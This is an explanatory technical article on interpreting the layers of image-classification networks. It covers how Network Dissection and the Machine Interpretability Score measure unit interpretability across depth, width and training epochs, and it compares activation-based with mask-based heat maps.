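# Interpretability of Vision Network Layers During Training, and Activation-Based Compared With Mask-Based Visual Explanations

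## Layers, activation maps and the two kinds of visual explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A common design is the convolutional neural network, which passes the picture through a long series of layers, each computing a new set of numbers from the previous set. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines what each layer computes by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores are mostly right. The finished weights are hard for a person to interpret.

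Researchers try to understand such networks in two ways. Some study the layers themselves, looking for the kinds of picture that activate a given part of a layer and asking whether a person can make sense of the pattern. Others start from one picture and one output and draw a heat map, an image-sized picture that marks how much each region supposedly mattered to that output. This work raises the questions of whether the interpretability of a network's layers changes during training, and how heat maps based on the network's internal activity compare with those made by hiding parts of the picture and watching the output change.

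### One image through a ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional network that appears often in research on both questions. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels and three colours deep. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products to get one number. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so it makes 112 stops across and 112 down, producing a 112 by 112 grid of numbers called a channel. The 64 filters produce 64 channels.

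The network then rescales the values in each channel and applies a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Some non-linear step of this kind is necessary, because a plain stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation, however many layers it had. Next, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and again moves two positions at a time, which halves the grid to 56 by 56. Four stages of further convolutions follow:

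| Part of the network | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Stage conv2 (3 blocks) | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Stage conv3 (4 blocks) | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Stage conv4 (6 blocks) | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Stage conv5 (3 blocks) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| Global average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |
| Final layer | none | 1,000 class scores |

Each of the 16 blocks contains three convolutions, which makes 48 layers. The first convolution and the final layer bring the total to the 50 in the name. A filter in a later layer spans all of that layer's input channels, so it can combine patterns that earlier filters picked out separately. Each block also has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. He and colleagues introduced shortcuts because plain networks became less accurate as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a plain 34-layer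 network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error rate, at 25.03% compared with 27.88%.

The last stage outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values. Global average pooling replaces the 49 values in each channel with their mean, leaving 2,048 numbers and no record of position. For each of the 1,000 classes, the final layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds the products to get a raw class score. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that sum to one.

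The term "class score" can mean either the raw score before conversion to a probability or the probability itself. If covering part of a photograph raises only the raw score for "Egyptian cat", the probability of "tabby cat" falls even though its raw score has not changed. A heat map based on changes in the class score can therefore look different depending on which number it uses.

### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

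A unit is a single channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron of another kind of layer. A channel's activation map is the grid of values it produces for one image. For example, the last stage of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 activation maps for each image, each 7 by 7.

Studies treat that grid differently, so their findings about "units" can concern different quantities. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and compared its strongest areas with regions that people had labelled. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) averaged each map into a single number, which records how strongly a unit responded to an image but not where.

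The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect one value in its activation map. In a ResNet-50 it starts at 7 pixels wide, the width of the first filter. The pooling step covers three neighbouring values whose windows start two pixels apart, which widens the field to 11 pixels, and later layers widen it much further. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a width of 483 pixels for the final grid, more than twice the width of the input, so in principle every pixel can affect all 49 positions.

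In practice, most of a unit's receptive field has little influence on its output. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a pixel at the centre reaches the unit along many more paths through the layers than a pixel near the edge. For idealised stacks of layers, they proved that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. They also showed that the width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The effective part therefore becomes a smaller share of the whole as a network gets deeper, and ResNet-style shortcuts make it smaller still.

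In a heat map, a value in the upper left of a 7 by 7 grid usually represents the upper left of the photograph. This reading is reasonable because the influence of pixels follows a bell curve, but it is approximate because pixels well outside the 32 by 32 pixel patch that one grid position covers also affect its value.

The effective receptive field, the area of the image that drives a unit, also changes with training, even though the network's design stays fixed. Luo and colleagues measured it in a ResNet trained to label the parts of street scenes. At the top convolutional layer, the full field was 505 pixels across, while the effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter before training to about 150 afterwards. The effective field also grew in a second network, trained to classify small images.

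Layer depth means a layer's place in the sequence. Early or shallow layers lie near the image, late or deep layers near the output.

### Training, epochs and checkpoints

A network begins with random weights. In supervised training, the network scores a batch of images that people have labeled, and the training procedure compares the scores with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256 images from ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, which takes 5,000 batches of that size. They trained for up to 600,000 batches, or 120 epochs.

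A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment during training. To follow a layer over time, a researcher saves a checkpoint after every epoch, runs the same measurement on each one, and compares the results with those for the randomly initialized network, which counts as epoch 0.

Self-supervised training takes its targets from the images or videos themselves instead of from labels. Bau and colleagues examined ten networks trained this way. The training tasks included restoring the colours of a picture, solving a jigsaw puzzle of image patches, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a frame. These networks have units and activation maps like any other, but they don't produce class scores. A meaningful heat map for a class such as "tabby cat" therefore requires adding a final layer and training it on labelled images.

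### Readable units and sound heat maps

Per-unit interpretability is the degree to which people can predict a unit's behaviour from example images, or match that behaviour to a named concept such as "lamp" or "striped". It is a property of the network as a whole and doesn't depend on any single image or output. The quality of a heat map depends on the method used to produce it and on the specific network, image and class. People often call both "interpretability", but a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

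Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to recognise scenes. They then applied a random rotation to the output of one layer, which had 256 units, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. They counted how many distinct visual concepts matched at least one unit, where a match means that the unit's strongest activations overlap the regions that people labelled with the concept. The count fell by 80%. But the rotation destroys no information, so a network that undoes it before the next layer returns the same output as the original for every image. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is separate from the power to tell classes apart, and that researchers have to measure it separately.

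Any method that works only from inputs and outputs must produce identical heat maps for the original and the rotated network, because the two networks give the same scores on every image, including images with parts covered up. Those maps could be excellent even though a person inspecting the rotated units would recognise far fewer concepts than in the original units.

A channel can also be easy to interpret when the heat map is misleading. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) recounts a well-known case from Ribeiro and colleagues, whose network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. If such a network had one channel that responded only to snow, anyone who looked through the images that activated it would understand it at once. A heat map that marked only the animal would still misrepresent what the network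 had used.

Higher classification accuracy does not mean more interpretable units either. On the project page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a ResNet-50 over 100 epochs of training. MIS is an automated estimate of how well people could predict a unit's response from example images. The average score rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy improved. This result covers only one network and one measure, but it is reason enough to examine the effect of training separately for each layer and each kind of network.

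### The two families of heat map

Activation-based methods build an explanation from the activation maps of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. They give each map a weight for the class being explained, add the weighted maps together and enlarge the coarse result to the size of the image. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights. Ayyar and colleagues call methods that need access to the network's internals "white box", a category that also includes techniques that trace the class score back to individual pixels. This access lets the user apply an activation-based method to different layers and see how the explanation changes.

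Mask-based methods need only a network's inputs and outputs, so they work even on a classifier whose weights are private. The simplest version slides a grey square across the image, and the network scores the altered image at each position. The drop in the class score measures the importance of the hidden part. Other versions search for the smallest blurred area that changes the score most. Ayyar and colleagues object that such a map can show that a network relies on the wrong region but cannot identify the layer or filter responsible, which limits its use for fixing the network. This limitation matters much more to an engineer who can alter the network than to an outside auditor.

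Activation-based and mask-based methods overlap somewhat. Score-CAM, an activation-based method described by Pham (2023) in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, turns each activation map into a mask over the image and takes its weights from the resulting class scores.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Pham divides the numerical evaluation of heat maps into localisation and faithfulness. Localisation is the degree to which a heat map falls on the labelled object or image region. One measure is the share of the map's total heat that lies inside a human-drawn box around the object. Another draws a box around the hottest connected area and computes its overlap with the human-drawn box. Faithfulness is the degree to which a heat map reflects what the network used for its output. Some tests of faithfulness remove pixels in order of their marked importance and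 track the class score. Others show the network only the marked region and record how much its confidence drops.

If a network distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful heat map highlights the snow and scores badly on localisation. A map that highlights the animal scores well even though it is unfaithful. Pham writes that localisation measures show how precisely a map picks out the regions that contributed to the decision. That holds only if the network based its decision on the object, which is often what the user of a heat map wants to find out. A box around a dog records where a person saw the dog, so a map's agreement with the box is evidence about the network only to the extent that the network and the person relied on the same pixels.

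Neither kind of test involves anyone looking at the heat map. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats benefit to people as a separate dimension and defines a measure for it called explanation utility, which is the probability that a person correctly predicts a model's behaviour on new cases with the explanation, minus the probability without it. A faithful heat map can still score zero if people predict the network's behaviour just as well without it.

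## What each layer responds to and how its interpretability is measured

Researchers measure how interpretable a unit is either by matching it to labelled concepts or by testing whether people can predict its response from example images. To describe a whole layer, they average its units' scores or count its interpretable units.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues introduced, relies on Broden, a collection of labelled images they assembled from five existing datasets. Broden covers 1,197 concepts of six types: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Labels for objects, parts and materials mark individual pixels, while a texture or scene label applies to the whole image. A program also gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

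The researchers leave the trained network's weights unchanged and run every Broden image through it. They then take four steps for each unit:

1. They collect the unit's activation maps for all the images and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the values exceed.
2. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, using weighted averages of neighbouring values to fill the gaps.
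3. They mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's active area.
4. They compare the active area with the labelled area for each concept and compute the intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that lie in both areas divided by the number that lie in at least one of them.

The researchers add up the pixel counts over the whole collection before dividing, so each unit gets one IoU per concept rather than one per image. They leave out images without labels of the relevant type. For instance, they can't use an image with only texture labels to test whether a unit detects lamps.

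Suppose the collection consists of two images of 1,000 pixels each, and a unit is active on 10 pixels, or 0.5% of the total. Eight of the active pixels are in the first image, where people have labelled 10 pixels as "lamp", and four of those eight fall on the lamp. The other two active pixels are in the second image, where the lamp covers 20 pixels, and one of those two falls on it. The active area and the lamp area share 4 + 1 = 5 pixels. Together they cover 14 pixels in the first image and 21 in the second, or 35 in all. The IoU is 5/35, or about 0.14.

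A unit counts as a concept detector if its IoU for some concept exceeds 0.04, so this one would be a lamp detector. When a unit exceeds the threshold for several concepts, the researchers keep only the best match. They score the layer by the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the score.

The small active area limits how high the IoU can go, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a unit whose active area lies entirely inside the labelled regions scores only about 0.05. In a 152-layer ResNet trained to recognise scenes, some units scored well above the cut-off, with the best unit for "train" reaching 0.29 and the best for "house" 0.14. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' relative order.

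The method can only find concepts that Broden contains. A unit may respond to a pattern that anyone would recognise and still score badly because Broden has no label for it.

### Concept types at different depths

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The network had learned to classify scenes. Raters had written a short phrase for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and a unit counted as interpretable if further raters agreed that the phrase fitted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the same work, broke these units down by concept type:

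| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

In conv1, 55 of the 57 interpretable units respond to colours or textures, compared with only 35 of the 194 in conv5. Object units are the largest group from conv3 onwards, but the change is gradual, and conv4 has more texture units than any other layer.

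The automatic counts of distinct concepts follow the same pattern. Colour and texture detectors dominate conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors appear in conv5. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They attribute this to later layers combining the outputs of earlier ones, which lets them represent more complicated things.

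The automatic labels are much less reliable in early layers, however. Raters accepted the Network Dissection label for 37% of the interpretable units in conv1 and 71% in conv5, whereas they accepted labels written by people for 82% and 91%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of first-layer units well. The detector count can therefore make an early layer look harder to understand than it is, and part of the apparent rise in interpretability with depth may come from Broden's vocabulary. People and the algorithm sometimes disagree in later layers too. Raters described one conv4 unit as responding to windows, while Network Dissection matched it to the texture "chequered".

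### Mixing the units of a layer

All of this assumes that single units are worth studying. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had earlier given reason to doubt this when they found that random combinations of units in late layers were as interpretable as the individual units. If that were generally true, most directions in activation space would correspond to interpretable concepts, and individual units would have no special status.

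Bau and colleagues tested this idea by rotating AlexNet's conv5, which cut the number of distinct concepts by 80%. They also rotated the layer part of the way, in several steps, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both, but it fell further in the scene network, which had more interpretable units to start with.

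Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the later layers from random weights. The original network classified 50.3% of scenes correctly. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so mixing the units by rotation had almost no effect on what the network could learn from them.

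Training seems to align some concepts with individual units. If concepts were equally likely to lie along any direction, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many. One likely reason for the alignment is that ReLU acts on each channel separately, so a mixture of channels is not interchangeable with a single channel during training.

A single unit can still respond to more than one concept. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responded to both horses and dogs. Testing a random rotation also does not rule out that some other set of directions would be easier to interpret than the original units.

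In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations through a larger set of new units, only a few of which are active at once. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the original units had an average MIS of 0.854, while the new ones reached up to 0.922 with ten times as many units. In a GoogLeNet layer whose average was already 0.912, the researchers saw no strong benefit. Individual units are a better starting point than random mixtures, but in some layers a learned combination can be more interpretable than either.

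The rotation experiment also showed that judging a unit by the few images that activate it most can make it seem more selective than it is. For some concepts, such as heads, these images looked as consistent for a blended unit as for the best single unit. The blended unit's weaker match showed up only in the IoU over the whole collection.

### Predicting a unit's response from examples

The second approach replaces the list of concepts with a prediction task designed by Judy Borowski and colleagues. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied it to 767 units from nine networks. One side of the screen shows nine images that activate a unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Two new images, one of each kind, appear in the middle, and the participant has to choose the one that activates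 the unit more strongly. The unit's score is the proportion of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Participants didn't need to know anything about neural networks, because they only had to decide which new image fit better with the strongly activating set. They completed at least five practice trials, and the main test included obvious questions to catch inattentive participants. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit.

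With photographs as examples, average scores were around 0.8 for all nine networks. Synthetic images, which a program had optimised to activate the unit, were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers compared the two.

Unlike Network Dissection, this task can give a high score to a unit whose pattern has no name. It uses only the average of each activation map, so it does not test where in the image the unit responds. A participant can also answer correctly by noticing what the weakly activating images have in common. A high score therefore means that people can predict the unit's response, but not necessarily that they can describe what it detects.

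The standard version of the task is also about as easy as it can be, because the two new images come from the extremes of the unit's response across ImageNet, and most images produce a much less extreme activation. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two networks by drawing the new images from less extreme parts of the range while keeping the example images the same. Scores fell sharply even when the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Units that scored high on the easy version did not necessarily score high on the harder ones.

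The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the strong end. They therefore expected the unit to behave similarly at moderate and extreme activations, rather than to have a different behaviour at moderate activations that the extreme examples could not have revealed. A score of 0.8 on the standard task seems to reflect an understanding of the unit's extremes rather than of its behaviour in general.

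### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. The MIS, which they introduced in 2024, uses the same task but replaces the participants with a measure of image similarity.

Let E₊ be the nine strongly activating examples and E₋ the nine weakly activating ones. The new images are q₊, which activates the unit strongly, and q₋, which activates it weakly. The function s(q, E) is the average similarity between image q and the nine images in set E. The calculation first finds how much more each new image resembles the strong examples than the weak ones:

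Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

It then converts the difference between these two numbers into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and turns zero into 0.5. The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5 as the difference grows. The MIS is the average of p over 20 tasks for the same unit, each with different images.

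Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.3. If q₋ has average similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, then Δ₋ is −0.1. The difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.4, which is positive, so p is above 0.5 and the calculation favours the correct answer.

The value of α given in the 2024 paper does not fit its results. Zimmermann and colleagues write that they set α to 0.16 so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as human scores. Multiplying by 0.16 gives a probability of only 0.52 in the example above. Because the similarity measure lies between −1 and 1, the difference can never exceed 4, so with this multiplier no unit could score above about 0.65. Yet the average scores of whole networks run from about 0.80 to 0.91. Dividing by 0.16 instead would give 0.92 in the example, which is in the right range, but the paper does not describe the calculation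 that way. Whatever the true constant is, it affects how far the scores spread from 0.5, but not which answer is more probable in a given task.

The similarity measure is DreamSim, which runs both images through several vision networks and compares the resulting lists of numbers. Its developers had adjusted these networks to agree with people's judgements of which images look alike, and this adjustment seems to matter for the MIS. The correlation between the MIS and human scores for individual units was 0.80 with DreamSim, compared with about 0.70 for DISTS and about 0.5 for LPIPS, two older similarity measures. All three did about equally well on the average scores of whole networks, so agreement on averages doesn't establish that a measure works for single units.

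A correlation of 0.80 is close to the highest possible with these data. Each human score comes from about 30 answers, so some of the variation between units is chance. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this noise and estimated that even a very good measure would reach only about 0.82.

They also used the MIS to predict human scores before collecting them. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. They then gave the two-choice task to 236 new participants. As predicted, people in both networks' tests did best on the units with the highest MIS, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on those with the lowest MIS. The correlation with human scores was 0.85 for the new units,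 partly because the selection favored very high and very low scores, which are easier to tell apart than scores in the middle.

The MIS has the same limits as the human task, including its focus on extreme activations. It also depends on the kind of example images used, so it isn't a fixed property of a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that designing networks to maximise the score could produce networks that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

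### Whether deeper layers are easier to interpret

The AlexNet counts show that the kind of concept changes with depth, but they don't show whether people generally find deeper units easier to predict. The human study and the MIS study had different results on that question.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the human scores of the tested units in each layer and compared the averages with the layers' positions. They found no substantial correlation for most of the nine networks. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million examples with CLIP, a method that learns to match images with captions. In both, later layers scored clearly higher. Networks of the same designs trained on ImageNet showed much smaller correlations. The researchers suggested that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

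In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to score more than 70 million units from 835 networks, leaving out each network's first and last layers. They sorted the layers by relative depth, divided them into 30 equal groups and plotted each group's average score. The averages start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and the group averages was 0.85.

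Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The 2023 study tested about 84 units per network. A ResNet-50 has more than 100 layers, counting the normalisation layers and block outputs that the study also sampled, so it tested fewer than one unit per layer on average. With 30 answers per unit, chance alone typically moves a score of 0.8 by about 0.07 in either direction, and units within a layer also differ.

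The researchers had chosen the earlier study's sample to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between whole networks. The averages on the 2024 depth curves mostly lie between about 0.78 and 0.90, so the earlier study could easily have missed a trend of that size within one network. The MIS study avoided this problem by scoring every unit in the layers it covered.

But the correlation of 0.85 makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for individual layers. Layers at the same relative depth have quite different scores, and averaging a large group of them cancels most of that variation. Across the ungrouped layers, the rank correlation was 0.43 and the linear correlation was 0.38. A straight-line relationship with depth therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation between individual layers, compared with about 72% of the variation between group averages. The 14% figure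 is the relevant one for predicting how interpretable a particular layer will be.

A single correlation is also a poor summary of a curve that falls, rises and falls again. In addition, the 2024 calculation pools layers from all the networks, whereas the 2023 study calculated a separate correlation for each network. There can be a weak trend across hundreds of networks even if most individual networks show no visible trend. The two studies are therefore compatible, because later layers can score somewhat higher on average even though depth poorly predicts any one layer's score.

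The early part of the MIS curve roughly resembles results from AlexNet, where raters found 59% of units interpretable in conv1, 49% in conv2 and 64% in conv3. Simple colour units in the earliest layers may be easy to recognise, while units in the next layers may respond to combinations that are harder to describe and do not yet correspond to objects. This explanation is tentative because AlexNet is one small network and the MIS curve excludes first layers.

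### Layer type and width

The MIS study also compared types of layer. In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Normalisation layers rescale their inputs, using statistics from a batch of images in batch normalisation and from a single image in layer normalisation. Linear layers had the highest average scores, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences were small, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that they were statistically significant because there were so many scores.

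These comparisons partly reflect the networks in which the layers occur, because few networks contain every type. For vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, the researchers scored only the linear layers in the attention heads. The advantage of linear layers is therefore not evidence that replacing a convolution with a linear layer would make a network easier to understand.

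Making a layer wider, which means adding units to it, might make each unit easier to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more features to represent than units will represent several features in the same unit. In a wider layer, more features would have a unit of their own.

Bau and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. They tripled the number of units in conv5 from 256 to 768 and trained the network on scenes. Accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than in the standard version, but the layer had many more concept detectors and covered more distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues then widened all the other convolutional layers except conv1 as well, and again found more distinct concepts. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of its ability to separate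 concepts, or that only so many concepts are useful for recognising scenes. The researchers also removed the fully connected layers near the output and added global average pooling, so width was not the only change in the experiment.

The count of distinct concepts also tends to favour wide layers, since having more units gives a layer more chances to match something in Broden. The MIS avoids this problem by averaging over units. In the 2024 study, wider convolutional and linear layers had higher average scores, with a linear correlation of 0.94 across only five group averages but 0.26 across individual layers. For batch normalisation layers, the correlation was 0.06. The low, middle and high parts of the score distribution all rose with the width of convolutional and linear layers, so the association did not come from a few exceptionally clear units.

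Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that wider layers could make networks more interpretable, but they caution that the cause may be something correlated with width, such as depth. In a ResNet-50, for example, the widest layers are also among the deepest.

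## How the interpretability of layers changes during training

Later layers tend to score higher for interpretability in fully trained networks, but this does not establish whether they are easier to interpret from the start or become so during training. Determining that requires measuring a series of checkpoints from the same training run, which only a few researchers have done.

### A ResNet-50 scored after every epoch

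Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs using the published A3 training recipe, and measured its accuracy and average MIS before training and after every epoch.

The untrained network already scored above the chance level of 0.5. A random filter applies the same calculation to every image, so the images that activate it most tend to have something in common. Judging by the example images, the network's units depended heavily on colour. A new bluish image is easy to match to nine bluish examples, so a unit can score above chance without having learned anything.

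In the first epoch, the average jumped to about 0.93, higher than for any of the 835 finished networks in the same study. It then fell while accuracy rose. The project page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* describes the fall as monotonic, meaning that the average never rose again.

The first-epoch jump in interpretability was largest in late layers and absent in early ones. Convolutional and batch normalisation layers behaved similarly. Late layers are also wider, so they dominate the average. In a ResNet-50, about four fifths of the convolutional channels are in the conv4 and conv5 stages. The curve for the whole network therefore mainly describes those two stages, and an early layer could follow a different course without changing it much.

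Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors for colours or basic shapes, because this is the quickest way to reduce the error. These features are weakly linked to certain classes. A blue picture, for example, is somewhat more likely to show a fish. Later in training, they suggest, the network replaces these detectors, which people find easy to understand, with more complex ones that are harder to make sense of.

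As support, the researchers show example images for units whose MIS dropped sharply between the second and the last epoch. The images fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because the researchers chose the units for their falling scores. A proper test would measure the complexity of each unit's preferred pattern at every checkpoint, independently of the MIS, and check whether the units whose patterns became more complex were the ones whose scores fell.

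The score could also fall because units begin responding to several unrelated patterns, which would make them harder to predict even if each pattern were simple. Part of the fall could also come from the measure itself. The researchers compared the MIS with human answers only for finished networks, so they don't know whether people would find the units of the epoch-1 network as predictable as a score of 0.93 implies.

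A single training run shows that a network's units can become less predictable while its accuracy improves. Zimmermann and colleagues report no repeats with different starting weights, training recipes or datasets, so their results don't establish how large the fall usually is, when it begins or whether other designs behave the same way. Across finished networks, they found a correlation of −0.54 between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS, which gives some support for the general trend. But those networks also differ in design and training data, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of longer training.

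### When lower and upper layers settle

Researchers examined layers during training long before the MIS existed. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet for 70 epochs. To see what activated a channel, they ran the network in reverse. They kept one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and passed the result back through the earlier layers to produce an image-sized picture of the pattern that caused the activation. Pooling discards positions, so they recorded where each maximum came from and used this to put the values back in place.

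Zeiler and Fergus made these pictures for randomly chosen channels in each layer at eight points between epochs 1 and 64. Each time, they used the training image that activated the channel most. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They concluded that researchers should let such networks train until fully converged.

This is compatible with the ResNet-50 result, in which the late layers gained most in the first epoch. The MIS measures how predictable a unit is at one moment, whereas Zeiler and Fergus looked for the point at which its pattern stopped changing. A late unit can become predictable in one epoch, by picking up a simple regularity such as colour, and still keep changing what it responds to for dozens of epochs.

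Their evidence is also informal. They judged the pictures by eye and did not define a numerical measure of convergence. Each picture depends on the single image that activates the channel most strongly, and they note that the picture changes abruptly when a different image becomes the strongest. If two images activate a channel almost equally, a tiny change in the weights could make the channel seem to have changed completely.

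### Concept detectors over training iterations

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to checkpoints of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million scene photographs. They measured only conv5, the last convolutional layer. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, or just over one epoch, which is roughly when the ResNet-50's average MIS peaked. The standard version of this AlexNet trained for 300,000 iterations, or 32 epochs, and the researchers followed the run to 3,000,000 iterations.

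Network Dissection found no evidence that units moved from one type of concept to another during training. Conv5 units did not become texture or material detectors before becoming object or part detectors. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that complex detectors replace simple ones, but doesn't refute it, because the two studies used different networks and training images. Network Dissection could also miss a simple early stage, because a unit that responds to a vague mixture of colour and brightness may not match any labelled concept well enough to count as a detector.

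Some units changed from one concept to another of the same type. Zhou and colleagues tracked six units. One already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Two others first detected roads, then one changed to cars and the other to airplanes. Roads often appear in pictures of cars, and runways in pictures of airplanes, so these units may have shifted from detecting an object's surroundings to detecting the object itself.

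The researchers trained three more copies of the network from different random starting weights. All three ended with similar numbers of detectors and nearly the same accuracy, about 50%. The final number of detectors therefore seems to depend little on the starting weights, although this comparison covers only the end of training.

Units also change during fine-tuning, when training continues on new data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, then did the reverse with a network trained on scenes. In each case, just over half of the 256 conv5 units kept their original concept. One unit in the first network changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and its best-matching concepts during fine-tuning included "white" and "crystalline".

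Of the 117 units that changed concept in that network, 109 had a new concept that resembled the old one. The resemblance was in shape for 47 units, texture for 31, colour for 18 and type of object for 13. Fine-tuning seems to adapt the patterns that units already respond to rather than replace them with unrelated ones.

Further training can raise or lower the number of distinct object detectors in a network, depending partly on what the network is learning. When the ImageNet network learned scenes, the number fell at first and then kept rising. When the scene network learned ImageNet, the number slowly declined.

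### Why detector counts can rise while the MIS falls

AlexNet gained object detectors as it trained on scenes, while the ResNet-50's average MIS was highest after one epoch. Neither study used both measures on the same checkpoints, so the difference may reflect the networks or the training images. Both trends could also occur in a single layer, because Network Dissection counts matches to a list of concepts, while the MIS estimates how well people could predict a unit's response from examples.

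Suppose a layer has 100 units. After one epoch, each unit responds to one of five colours and has an MIS of 0.93, and none detects objects. By the end of training, 40 units detect 30 different objects and have an MIS of 0.90 each. The other 60 respond to patterns that are not on the list of concepts and have an MIS of 0.80 each. The average MIS has fallen from 0.93 to 0.84, while the number of distinct concepts has risen from 5 to 30.

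A unit can become less predictable even as it becomes a better detector. For example, suppose a unit switches from detecting blue to detecting cars. Its activations may overlap the labelled cars very well, but cars vary in colour and viewing angle, so the images that activate it look less alike than the blue ones did, and its MIS could fall.

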